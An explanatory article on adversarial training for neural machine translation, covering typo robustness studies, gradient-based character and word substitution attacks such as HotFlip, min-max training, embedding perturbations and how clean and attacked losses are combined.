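# Adversarial Training for Neural Machine Translation: Robustness Gains and Costs

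## What is adversarial training of a translation model?

Adversarial training makes a neural network less sensitive to small changes in its input. During training, an attack alters each input so that the network does badly on it, and the network learns to give the answer that was correct for the original. The best-known formulation comes from image recognition. In neural machine translation, a single network learns to translate from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. Here, the attack misspells or rewords the source sentence, and the network learns to produce the right translation anyway.

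### How a translation model works

The models in question have two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, that is, lists of numbers, and a decoder turns those vectors into a sentence in the target language. The decoder works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, wrote the probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ as a product with one factor per token:

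$$P(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one and adds it to the context for the next step. This continues until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker. Most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and discards the less likely ones. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, an error in interpreting a single source word can cause errors throughout the rest of the translation.

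Training uses the same probabilities. For each source sentence there is a human translation, the reference, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of that reference:

$$L(\theta;x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta)$$

Suppose the reference translation has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is $-\ln(0.36)$, about 1.0. If a typo in the source lowers the first probability to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.9. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the source sentence to raise it.

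The damage a typo does depends partly on the model's unit of input. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary, which typically held 30,000 to 50,000 words when *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed the problem of translating words outside it. Word-level models commonly replace all such words with the same "unknown" token. A misspelt word is nearly always outside the vocabulary, so a typo more or less deletes the word.

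Sennrich and colleagues handled rare words by splitting them into subwords. Their algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, repeating this a set number of times. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones in pieces. In their toy example, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". This solves the problem of rare words but not typos. Swapping two letters to get "lwoer" makes the same merges yield "l", "w", "o" and "er", which loses "low", the piece that carried the meaning.

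Character-level models take letters as input, so they have no unknown words, but their sequences are much longer. Several of the experiments use a hybrid called charCNN (character convolutional neural network). Its encoder still takes words as its units, but the model computes each word's vector from its letters, using filters that slide along the spelling.

### BLEU

Nearly all the results in this field are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. For each sequence length from one to four words, the usual version computes the fraction of the machine translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the score if the translation is too short.

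Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a machine translation has "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". The translation matches the reference in seven of its eight words, five of its seven word pairs, four of its six three-word sequences and three of its five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.25, and the fourth root of that is 0.71, so the BLEU score is 71. "The committee will reconvene on Monday morning" is a good translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

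The example is a little unfair, because researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which avoids most such zeros. But BLEU still needs exact word matches and cannot recognise synonyms, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. A fall from 40 to 10 on the same test set is clearly a collapse, but a difference of half a point between two models is little evidence by itself that one translates better.

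### What typos did to translation models in 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation models that work from letters did not cope with misspellings, even though most of the letters were still there. They took transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, corrupted the source sentences, and had several models translate them into English. They created artificial errors by swapping two adjacent letters, shuffling all the letters of a word, or replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also used real human errors from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners.

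The charCNN model scored 42.54 BLEU on clean French text, 17.42 on text with human errors, and 8.26 on text with keyboard typos. Keyboard typos lowered a German subword model's score from 34.22 to 0.61, which means it produced almost no usable translation. Correcting the text first recovered only a small part of the loss. Human errors lowered Google Translate's French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and Google's spell-checker raised it only to 21.4.

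The keyboard condition put a typo in every word, and the human errors replaced about 40 percent of the words in the French text. Both are more errors than most people make. But Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered words in German and found that translation quality dropped substantially even when the share was small. A native speaker of German also had no trouble translating a scrambled passage that all the models failed to translate.

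These figures are dated. The French model was trained on 235,000 sentence pairs, which is tiny by present standards. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that recent multilingual models and large language models are far more robust to many kinds of noise than earlier ones, although none of the open models they examined used any technique designed to improve robustness. Typos still lower language models' scores, by amounts that vary a good deal with the task, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025).

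### Kinds of attack

Belinkov and Bisk corrupted sentences without using the models, so their corruptions are black-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters or gradients and must either edit the input at random or query the model and observe its outputs. A white-box attack uses the parameters and the gradients, the derivatives that indicate which change to the input would raise the loss fastest.

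White-box attacks can be much stronger than random ones. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) had both kinds of attacker try to remove one chosen word from a translation. On French sentences, the white-box attacker needed 1.9 character changes on average when it succeeded, and the random one needed 7.7. The gap was much smaller when the goal was to damage the translation in any way by editing every word, because almost any attack worked on models of that period.

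Attacks also differ in what they edit. A character-level attack replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters inside words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked the German sentence "1901 wurde eine Frau namens Auguste in eine medizinische Anstalt in Frankfurt gebracht" (in 1901 a woman named Auguste was taken to a medical institution in Frankfurt). Changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" changed the woman's name in the English output from "Augustine" to "Rutgers". The model already made errors on the unaltered sentence, giving the year as 1931 and the place as France.

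A word-level attack replaces, inserts, deletes or reorders whole words. For example, Michel and colleagues' attack changed the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) to "construisant faire cela ?" (building do this?). White-box and black-box attackers can both make either kind of edit.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. They wrote it for image classifiers. For a translation model it becomes

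$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta;x',y)\right]$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of altered sentences that the attacker may use in place of $x$. The inner maximum is the attack: among the allowed versions of the sentence, find the one on which the current model does worst. The outer minimum is the training: adjust the parameters so that even this worst version has a low loss. Note that $y$ does not change. The model must produce the original reference from the altered sentence.

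In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The attack searches for an $x'$ that gives the current model a high loss, and the training step then treats $x'$ as an ordinary source sentence and updates the parameters. The next step repeats this with new sentences and the updated model. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) formulates the inner problem for word substitutions as a search for the sentence that most raises $-\log P(y\mid x')$ while keeping $\mathcal{R}(x',x)$, a measure of its distance from the original, below a bound $\epsilon$.

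The attraction of the formula is that it states a guarantee. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, it is small for every allowed edit, including those that nobody has thought of trying. There are two conditions, and both matter for translation. The guarantee says nothing about edits outside $S(x)$, and it holds only if the attack really finds the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that gradient methods come close to the maximum for images. (The resulting defence was far from perfect: on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their network still classified only 46 percent of images correctly under a strong white-box attack.)

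Text is harder to attack with gradients than images are. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one percent and follow the gradient in steps that small, but letters have no intermediate values, so an attack on text has to choose among separate edits. A sentence of twenty five-letter words has about $10^{42}$ possible versions if at most one letter per word is replaced. Attackers therefore use gradients to estimate which edits are promising, and accept a good one without knowing whether it is the best. The damage they find is a lower bound on the worst case, so a model that withstands the attack may still fail on a sentence that the search missed.

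For images, $S(x)$ usually contains every version of the picture in which each pixel changes by at most a tiny fixed amount, so that a person sees the same picture. Michel and colleagues observe that text has no standard distance of this kind, and that a reader generally notices even a single changed letter. A noticeable change is harmless if it preserves the meaning, but it may not. For example, changing one letter turns the German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked). A model that then writes "naked" has translated correctly, and training it to answer "night" would teach it an error.

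Ebrahimi and colleagues dealt with this by allowing a character edit only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary. The rule seems sensible for misspellings, but it has no counterpart for word-level attacks, which replace one real word with another. In Michel and colleagues' example, "he's very friendly" replaces "he's very adversarial", a one-word change that reverses the meaning.

### Corrupting once or attacking at every step

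Some methods called adversarial training do not solve the inner maximum, even approximately. Belinkov and Bisk also trained models on noisy text, but they corrupted the training set once for each type of noise, before training began. Such a model learns to do well on a sample of random edits, but the objective in the formula is to do well on the worst edit. The worst edit depends on the model's parameters, so it changes as the model improves, while the edits in a fixed corpus stay the same.

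An on-the-fly attack generates adversarial examples against the model's current parameters during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new examples for every mini-batch, the small group of sentences used for each parameter update, which made training about three times slower. *PAEG* (2022), a method that attacks phrases, generates new examples less often. It trains the model to convergence, generates a set of adversarial examples against it, continues training on those, and repeats. A fixed noisy corpus requires very little extra computation by comparison, so an on-the-fly attack is worthwhile only if it provides robustness that random noise does not.

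Judging whether adversarial training works requires three measurements: translation quality under the attack used in training, on clean text, and under attacks not used in training. The first alone can make a defence look much better than it is. When Belinkov and Bisk trained their French charCNN on keyboard typos, its BLEU score under keyboard typos rose from 8.26 to 38.88, but its score on clean text fell from 42.54 to 38.49. On text with two adjacent letters swapped in each word, a similarly ordinary mistake, it scored 10.56, compared with 10.52 for the model trained without typos.

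## How can an attack be computed at every training step?

An on-the-fly attack has to find damaging edits for every sentence in every mini-batch. A sentence of twenty five-letter words has 2,500 versions with a single letter replaced, assuming a 26-letter alphabet. Finding the most damaging version by running the model on each and comparing the losses takes 2,500 forward passes (a forward pass computes the loss from the input). Ordinary training needs one forward pass per sentence and one backward pass, which computes the gradients from the loss. Testing every edit would make training about a thousand times slower, which is impractical, so the attacks used in training estimate the effect of each edit from the gradients instead.

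### Ranking every letter replacement at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an estimate that many later attacks on text use. The paper developed it against a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics, and it applies to translation almost unchanged.

A character-level model receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet. The entry for the letter that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing the letter $a$ with $b$ therefore changes two numbers: the entry for $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for $b$ rises from 0 to 1. A backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry, including those that are 0. Each derivative estimates how much the loss would rise if that entry rose by one. The estimated effect of the replacement is then the derivative for the new letter minus the derivative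 for the old one:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

where $x_{ij}^{(b)}$ is the entry for $b$ at the $j$-th letter of the $i$-th word.

Suppose the source sentence contains the German word "Haus" (house), the loss is 1.0, and the attacker is considering three replacements for the "u". The derivatives in this example are invented.

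| Replacement | Derivative for new letter | Derivative for "u" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hais" | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| "Haks" | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| "Hazs" | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 |

The attacker picks "Hazs", which has an estimated loss of 2.7. The same backward pass gives the derivatives for every other position, so the attacker can rank all 2,500 replacements by subtraction.

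The true loss on "Hazs" might be 1.8 or 5. The derivative gives the slope of the loss at the original sentence, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays the same between the original and the altered sentence. In a neural network the slope generally changes, so only another forward pass can give the true loss.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

The same subtraction works for the other character edits, because each amounts to several replacements. Swapping two letters of "Haus" to get "Huas" replaces the "a" with "u" and the "u" with "a". Inserting an "r" to get "Hraus" replaces "a" with "r", "u" with "a" and "s" with "u", and puts an "s" in the empty position after the end of the word. Deleting a letter moves each letter after it back one position. The estimate for an edit is the sum of the estimates for its replacements.

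An insertion near the start of a long word may get a high total simply because it adds up many terms. To make edits comparable, Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the total in *HotFlip* by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector that represents the edit, where $N$ is the number of replacements. For "Hraus", this length is $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8. In their later work on translation, they tried two such corrections and found that they made little difference.

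The *HotFlip* attacker chose a replacement about 80 percent of the time. For training, Ebrahimi and colleagues dropped insertions and deletions because they took $n$ times as long to generate, where $n$ is the maximum word length. Their translation models, however, trained on all four edits, in the same proportions as in real human errors.

### Replacing whole words

Word-level attacks use the same estimate in a different form. A network does not calculate with one-hot vectors for long. Its first step is to look up an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers that represents the word. By the chain rule, the derivative for a candidate word's one-hot entry equals the product of that word's embedding and the gradient at that position. Subtracting the old word's derivative from the new word's gives the formula that Michel and colleagues maximise over all positions $i$ and all words $\hat{w}$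 in the vocabulary:

$$\left[\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w}_i\right]^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i}L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here the bold letters are embeddings and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The bracket is the move from the old word to the new one. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the product is large when the move is long and in roughly that direction. As a made-up example with two-number embeddings, suppose the old word is (0.5, 0.5), the new word is (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient is (2, −1). The move is then (0.5, −0.3), and the estimated rise in the loss is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 1.3.

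A twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words give 800,000 candidates. A single matrix multiplication scores them all, and Michel and colleagues note that this takes no more computation than the model's own scores over the output vocabulary. They also found that the attack improved when they kept only the sign of each number in the gradient.

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* uses a variant of the formula. It takes candidate words from a language model and ranks them by the cosine of the angle between the move and the gradient, so a long move has no advantage over a short one in the same direction. The original formula is still used outside translation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a language model's output traces to find word changes that make the traces less useful for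 training another model.

The attacker need not use the same loss as the training. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack raises the ordinary training loss. Michel and colleagues instead maximise

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x},y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\bigl(1-p(y_t\mid \hat{x},y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\bigr)$$

which rises as the model becomes more likely to get each token wrong, given that the earlier tokens were right. The difference lies in which tokens are worth attacking. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.01 adds 4.5 to the ordinary loss, and lowering it further to 0.0001 adds another 4.6, although the token was already lost. With Michel and colleagues' loss, the first change adds 2.3 and the second adds 0.01. Their attack therefore gains little from tokens that the model already gets wrong and concentrates on those it still gets right. They use this loss only to choose the edits.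 The model then trains on the altered sentence with the ordinary loss.

### One-shot, greedy and beam search

The ranking identifies the best single edit, but an attack usually makes several, and each one changes the gradients. A one-shot attack chooses all its edits using the original sentence's gradients. A greedy attack makes the best edit, runs the model on the altered sentence to get new gradients, and repeats. Beam search does the same for several partly altered sentences in parallel and drops the less promising ones at each step. The table shows approximately how much computation each method needs to make ten letter edits to a 100-letter sentence, with a beam of five sentences for beam search.

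| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, from gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy, from gradients | 10 | 10 |
| Beam, from gradients | 50 | 50 |
| Beam, measuring the loss for every candidate | 130,000 | 0 |

Beam search's extra passes make the attack stronger. In *HotFlip*, beam search could change up to 10 percent of the characters in a news story. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of stories, even when success required the classifier to be 90 percent confident of the wrong topic. Greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high. For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues improved the beam search by ranking each altered sentence by its measured loss so far plus the estimated gain from the next edit. The earlier version had added up estimates for every edit. They used the improved search only for their hardest task, forcing a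 particular wrong word into the translation, and used greedy search to remove a word.

One-shot attacks are weaker because they choose each edit as if the rest of the sentence would stay unchanged. If a model can recover a misspelt noun from the verb beside it, the most damaging edit to the noun depends on whether the verb is still legible. A one-shot attack that misspells both words chooses the edit to the noun without accounting for the edit to the verb.

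### What an attack adds to training time

Training still uses one-shot attacks because they take less computation. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues altered 20 percent of the characters in each text, choosing the replacements with the highest estimates after one backward pass. Their translation attack picks the best edit for each word separately and alters every word in parallel, which avoids sorting the edits across the whole sentence. This version made training about three times slower. Michel and colleagues applied the three word substitutions with the highest estimates and reported that training took less than twice as long as normal.

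These multiples roughly match a count of the passes. Training on a clean sentence and its attacked version takes a forward and a backward pass for each, and computing the attack may take another pair. A greedy attack with ten edits would add about ten pairs to every step, and the beam search in the table would add fifty. Training that takes a day would take well over a week with the greedy attack and more than a month with the beam search.

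Word substitution is slower when other models have to check the candidates. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, reimplemented the doubly adversarial method, which uses two language models that are together about twice the size of the translation model. Training took 3.5 times as long as normal on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, and 12 hours instead of 3 on a small English-German set. Their own method trains a small language model alongside the translation model to propose damaging substitutions directly. With it, training took 1.5 times as long as normal on the large set and 5 hours on the small one. They considered Seq2Sick, an existing attack that takes 200 gradient steps, unusable for training.

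### How good is the estimate?

Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimate on their German test set. They replaced one letter in every word, each time choosing the replacement with the highest estimate, and compared the estimated rise in the loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means the two measures are unrelated and 1 means they rank the sentences identically. The estimates also varied less than the true values. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits.

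The test supports that conclusion only indirectly. Each data point is a whole sentence with every word altered, so the correlation measures how well the estimate predicts which sentences the changes will harm most. An attacker instead needs to know which letter to choose within a given word. Both measures are also sums, so long sentences will tend to score high on both, which could account for part of the 0.61 correlation.

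Their comparison with random edits is also mixed. When both attackers replaced a letter in every word of the French test set, the gradient-based attacker lowered BLEU to 4.27 and the random one to 6.98. When they swapped adjacent letters instead, the random attacker did slightly more damage in German (4.74, compared with 4.94) and in Czech. Almost any attack broke these models, but the pattern makes sense. A word has only a few pairs of adjacent letters to swap but dozens of possible replacements, so ranking the options can help more with replacements.

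The most direct test comes from a different task, attacking dense retrievers, which are search systems that match queries and passages by comparing their vectors. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared the gradient ranking of replacement words with the true ranking. The top-ranked word was the best one 9 percent of the time, and the top ten contained the best word 58 percent of the time. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, that is far better than chance, but an attack that always uses the top-ranked word will usually miss the best one. Su and colleagues use the ranking to shortlist 150 candidates per step, run the model on them and keep the best. This is sensible for an attacker with time to spare but far too slow for a training loop.

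*ADAPT* (2026) reports a similar check on a language model. The highest-ranked tokens brought a disproportionate share of the real improvements, but in the middle of the ranking a token's rank was almost unrelated to its value, so the estimate missed many useful replacements. It also favoured some common tokens and consistently undervalued others. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes such errors to distance, because the straight-line estimate is most accurate close to the original embedding and many replacements are far from it. Michel and colleagues (2019) had the same concern and limited one of their attacks to the ten nearest neighbours of the original word, partly to keep its meaning and partly to keep the estimate plausible.

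### Training against an attack that misses the maximum

A one-shot attack falls short of the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula because its estimate for each edit is rough and it ignores how the edits interact.

In *HotFlip*'s classification experiments, training on one-shot attacks protected the model much better than training on random letter replacements, but a stronger beam-search attack still succeeded most of the time. Before adversarial training, the beam-search attack succeeded on 98.16 percent of the news stories it was tried on. Training on random letter replacements lowered that rate to 95.63 percent, and training on one-shot attacks lowered it to 69.32 percent. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to the attack at test time being stronger than the one in training.

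The kind of error probably matters too. If the estimate's errors were random, an attack that missed an edit in one pass through the training data might well find it in a later one, because the gradients keep changing. A consistent bias against certain tokens, like the one in *ADAPT*, would make the attack miss the same edits every time. Nobody seems to have measured this for translation models.

Gradients can also mislead an attacker. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier whose gradients were deliberately distorted so that HotFlip usually wasted its first replacement on the first word of the text. A single replacement changed the original classifier's prediction on 31.7 percent of the examples, while the distorted classifier required two replacements for a similar share. There is little basis for assuming that adversarial training distorts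 gradients by accident, but the loss on the training attack would fall whether the model had become more robust or its gradients had become less informative. This is a good reason to test the model with attacks that do not use gradients.

### Edits that change the subwords

Another difficulty with subword models is that a typo can change the number of units, while the formulas only cover edits that replace one unit with another. Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of the French "fenêtres" (windows), which their tokeniser splits into "fenêtre" and "s". Misspelt as "fenêpres", it becomes "f", "en", "ê", "pre" and "s", and a standard model translated "petites fenêpres" as "small chicks". The backward pass on the original sentence gives gradients for the two original pieces, and there is no obvious way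 to use them to score the five new ones.

Michel and colleagues largely do not address the problem. For subword models, they choose substitutions using the original split, join the pieces into text, and split the text again. The model may then receive different units from those the attack evaluated, so the estimate can be wrong even where the straight-line assumption holds.

During training, Park and colleagues keep each word's spelling but change how it is split into pieces, looking for the split that most raises the loss. Because the number of pieces varies between splits, they average the embeddings of the pieces in each split, average the gradients in the original split, and apply the usual formula to the averages. This is makeshift, since the model never receives an averaged vector, but it seems to work. With typos in half the words of a French test set, their model scored 21.8 BLEU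 and the standard model 11.4, although neither had trained on misspelt text.

### Perturbing the embeddings instead

One can avoid the search over edits altogether. Embeddings are continuous, so an attack can shift them slightly in the direction of the gradient, just as an attack on an image shifts the brightness of its pixels. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$ and add

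$$r_{\text{adv}}=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{s}L(\theta;s,y)$$

This attack takes a step of fixed length $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient. If the gradient were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and a step of length 1 would be (0.6, 0.8). The estimated rise in the loss is the length of the step times the length of the gradient, here 1 × 5 = 5, and no other step of the same length has a higher estimate. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass and no ranking of candidates. Because the step can be short, the straight-line estimate is also more reliable than for a jump to another word. A model could make any fixed step negligible by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the embeddings to a standard size.

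The drawback is that the shifted vectors do not correspond to any words. Someone who attacks a translation system types text and cannot reach the embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues present their method as a regulariser, a technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, rather than as a defence. It regularises better than random noise of the same size, because a random step in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient and hardly changes the loss.

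Most work on translation has used the method this way. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, shifted the embeddings on the source side, the target side or both. Shifting both raised one English-German model from 29.15 to 29.61 BLEU on clean text, while shifting only the source side gave 29.04. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, took several small steps instead of one. They deliberately kept the number low because they wanted to improve translation of clean text and considered very strong perturbations harmful to that aim.

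The method provides some defence against real edits. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to characters for the *HotFlip* comparison, it lowered the beam-search attacker's success rate from 98.16 to 87.43 percent. This was better than training on random replacements but much worse than training on real altered text, which lowered the rate to 69.32 percent. *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) combines the two approaches. It first attacks the embeddings, then deletes some source tokens at random and replaces others with their nearest neighbours among the altered embeddings, so that the model trains on sentences someone could type.

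## How are clean and attacked sentences combined in training?

### One training step

A training step with an on-the-fly attack uses gradients twice, first to alter the source sentences and then to update the model. With a one-shot attack, the step goes as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch of sentence pairs $(x,y)$.
2. Run the model on each $x$ and compute the loss $\text{NLL}(x,y)$.
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the source letters or embeddings. Leave the parameters $\theta$ unchanged.
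4. Rank the allowed edits by their estimated effect and apply the best ones to get $\hat{x}$.
5. Pair $\hat{x}$ with the original reference $y$.
6. Run the model on $\hat{x}$ and compute $\text{NLL}(\hat{x},y)$.
7. Combine the two losses into a single loss $L'$.
8. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of $L'$ with respect to $\theta$, and update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L'$.
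9. Discard $\hat{x}$ and return to step 1.

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the ordinary training loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Step 8 treats $\hat{x}$ as ordinary text and does not account for how the edits depend on the model. Each time a sentence recurs, the attack starts from the clean version, so edits do not accumulate. Some methods, such as *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, also alter the target words that the decoder receives as context.

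### The mixing weight

For step 7, Michel and colleagues take a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L'(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\,\text{NLL}(x,y)+\alpha\,\text{NLL}(\hat{x},y)$$

The combined loss gives the attacked sentence's loss a weight of $\alpha$ and the clean sentence's loss a weight of $1-\alpha$. In the earlier three-token example, the loss was 1.0 on the clean sentence and 4.9 after a typo. The combined loss is then 1.0 for $\alpha=0$, 2.95 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 4.9 for $\alpha=1$.

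An invented example with two possible updates to the model illustrates the effect of $\alpha$. Update A improves the model a little on both sentences, while update B improves it a lot on the attacked sentence but makes it somewhat worse on the clean one.

| | Clean loss | Attacked loss | $L'$ at $\alpha=0$ | $L'$ at $\alpha=0.5$ | $L'$ at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.95 | 4.9 |
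| Update A | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.85 | 4.8 |
| Update B | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

A gives the lower loss at $\alpha=0$. B gives the lower loss at 0.5 and 1, although B makes the model worse on clean text. The switch happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.17, so even a small weight on attacked sentences can reduce quality on clean text when the possible gain on attacked sentences is much larger.

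Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary training, so there is no reason to compute the attack. At $\alpha=0.5$, every update weights the clean and attacked versions of a sentence equally, and both are paired with the same reference. At $\alpha=1$, the update uses only the loss on the attacked sentence, but the model still has to process the clean sentence to compute the gradients the attack needs.

Filling half of each mini-batch with clean examples and half with attacked ones also gives the two equal weight. Ivgi and Berant (2021) did this for sentiment classification and question answering in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*.

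### Attacked sentences alone, or both kinds?

Mądry and colleagues trained their image classifiers on attacked pictures alone, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. Their formula suggests this should be enough. If the set of allowed inputs $S(x)$ includes the original $x$, the worst loss in the set is at least as high as the loss on $x$, so lowering the worst loss also lowers the upper bound on the clean loss.

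Ebrahimi and colleagues knew of this result, but found that their translation models needed both clean and attacked sentences to get a good BLEU score on clean text. They published no scores for a model trained only on attacked sentences, so it is unclear how much worse such a model would translate clean text.

This is probably because their attack misspells every word, so a model with $\alpha=1$ would be trained on almost no correctly spelt source words. In effect, the attack cannot choose the clean sentence, so the loss on the attacked sentence is no longer an upper bound on the loss on the clean one. Attacked pictures, by contrast, are so close to the originals that a model trained on them still learns about clean pictures.

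Michel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their attack replaces only three words, and at $\alpha=1$ translation quality on clean sentences held up when the replacements were misspellings but fell when they could be any word. The need for clean sentences in training therefore seems to depend on the attack, and is probably greatest for attacks that leave few words intact.

### Adding noise that the attack cannot produce

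Training on a single attack can leave a model vulnerable to other kinds of error. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack makes one edit per word. Such edits account for 80 percent of the human errors in their German data, 70 percent in French and 64 percent in Czech. The attack cannot produce the remaining errors or most of Belinkov and Bisk's shuffled words.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also trained a model with half of its adversarial examples from the white-box attack and half from black-box noise, which consisted of human errors and shuffled words. The white-box examples supply the edits that hurt a particular model most, which random noise rarely produces. The black-box examples cover errors that one edit per word cannot produce, such as shuffled words, which the model trained only on white-box attacks handled badly.

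The equal shares stay fixed throughout training, and Ebrahimi and colleagues report no other split. The shares could be tuned like $\alpha$, but the right choice depends on the noise a developer expects. One who expects typos from ordinary users would want more human errors, and one who expects deliberate attacks would want more white-box examples. The mixture also leaves out any kind of noise that its designers did not anticipate.

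The idea has a precedent in image recognition called ensemble adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks computed against several other models. Belinkov and Bisk used the name for combining several types of noise, but none of their noise came from attacking a model.

### Tying the two predictions together

In the weighted average, the model learns from the attacked sentence by raising the probability of the reference translation. A consistency loss instead asks the model to make the same predictions for the attacked sentence as for the clean one. Its general form is

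$$L=\text{NLL}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\text{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat{x},y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{w}p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose that for the German word "Haus" the model gives "house" a probability of 0.7, "home" 0.2 and "building" 0.1. When "Haus" is misspelled, it gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The KL divergence between the clean and misspelled predictions is $0.7\ln 3.5+0.2\ln 1+0.1\ln\frac{1}{6}$, or about 0.70. It falls to zero once the model predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the misspelled word too. The ordinary loss would keep pushing the probability of "house" towards 1, although "home" may also be a good translation.

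*AdvAug* (2020) uses such a term at every position of the translation. The stated advantage is that the model learns from the full distribution over the vocabulary that it predicts for the clean example, whereas a reference translation gives it only one correct word per position.

Consistency losses are meant to prevent instability, where the translation changes although the meaning of the source has not. In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym, and nearly 70 percent of the translations changed. Not all of these changes were errors, since a sentence usually has several good translations. But in one example, a synonym swap changed the translation from "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI" to "They are not afraid to make Go AI", which wrongly leaves out the difficulties.

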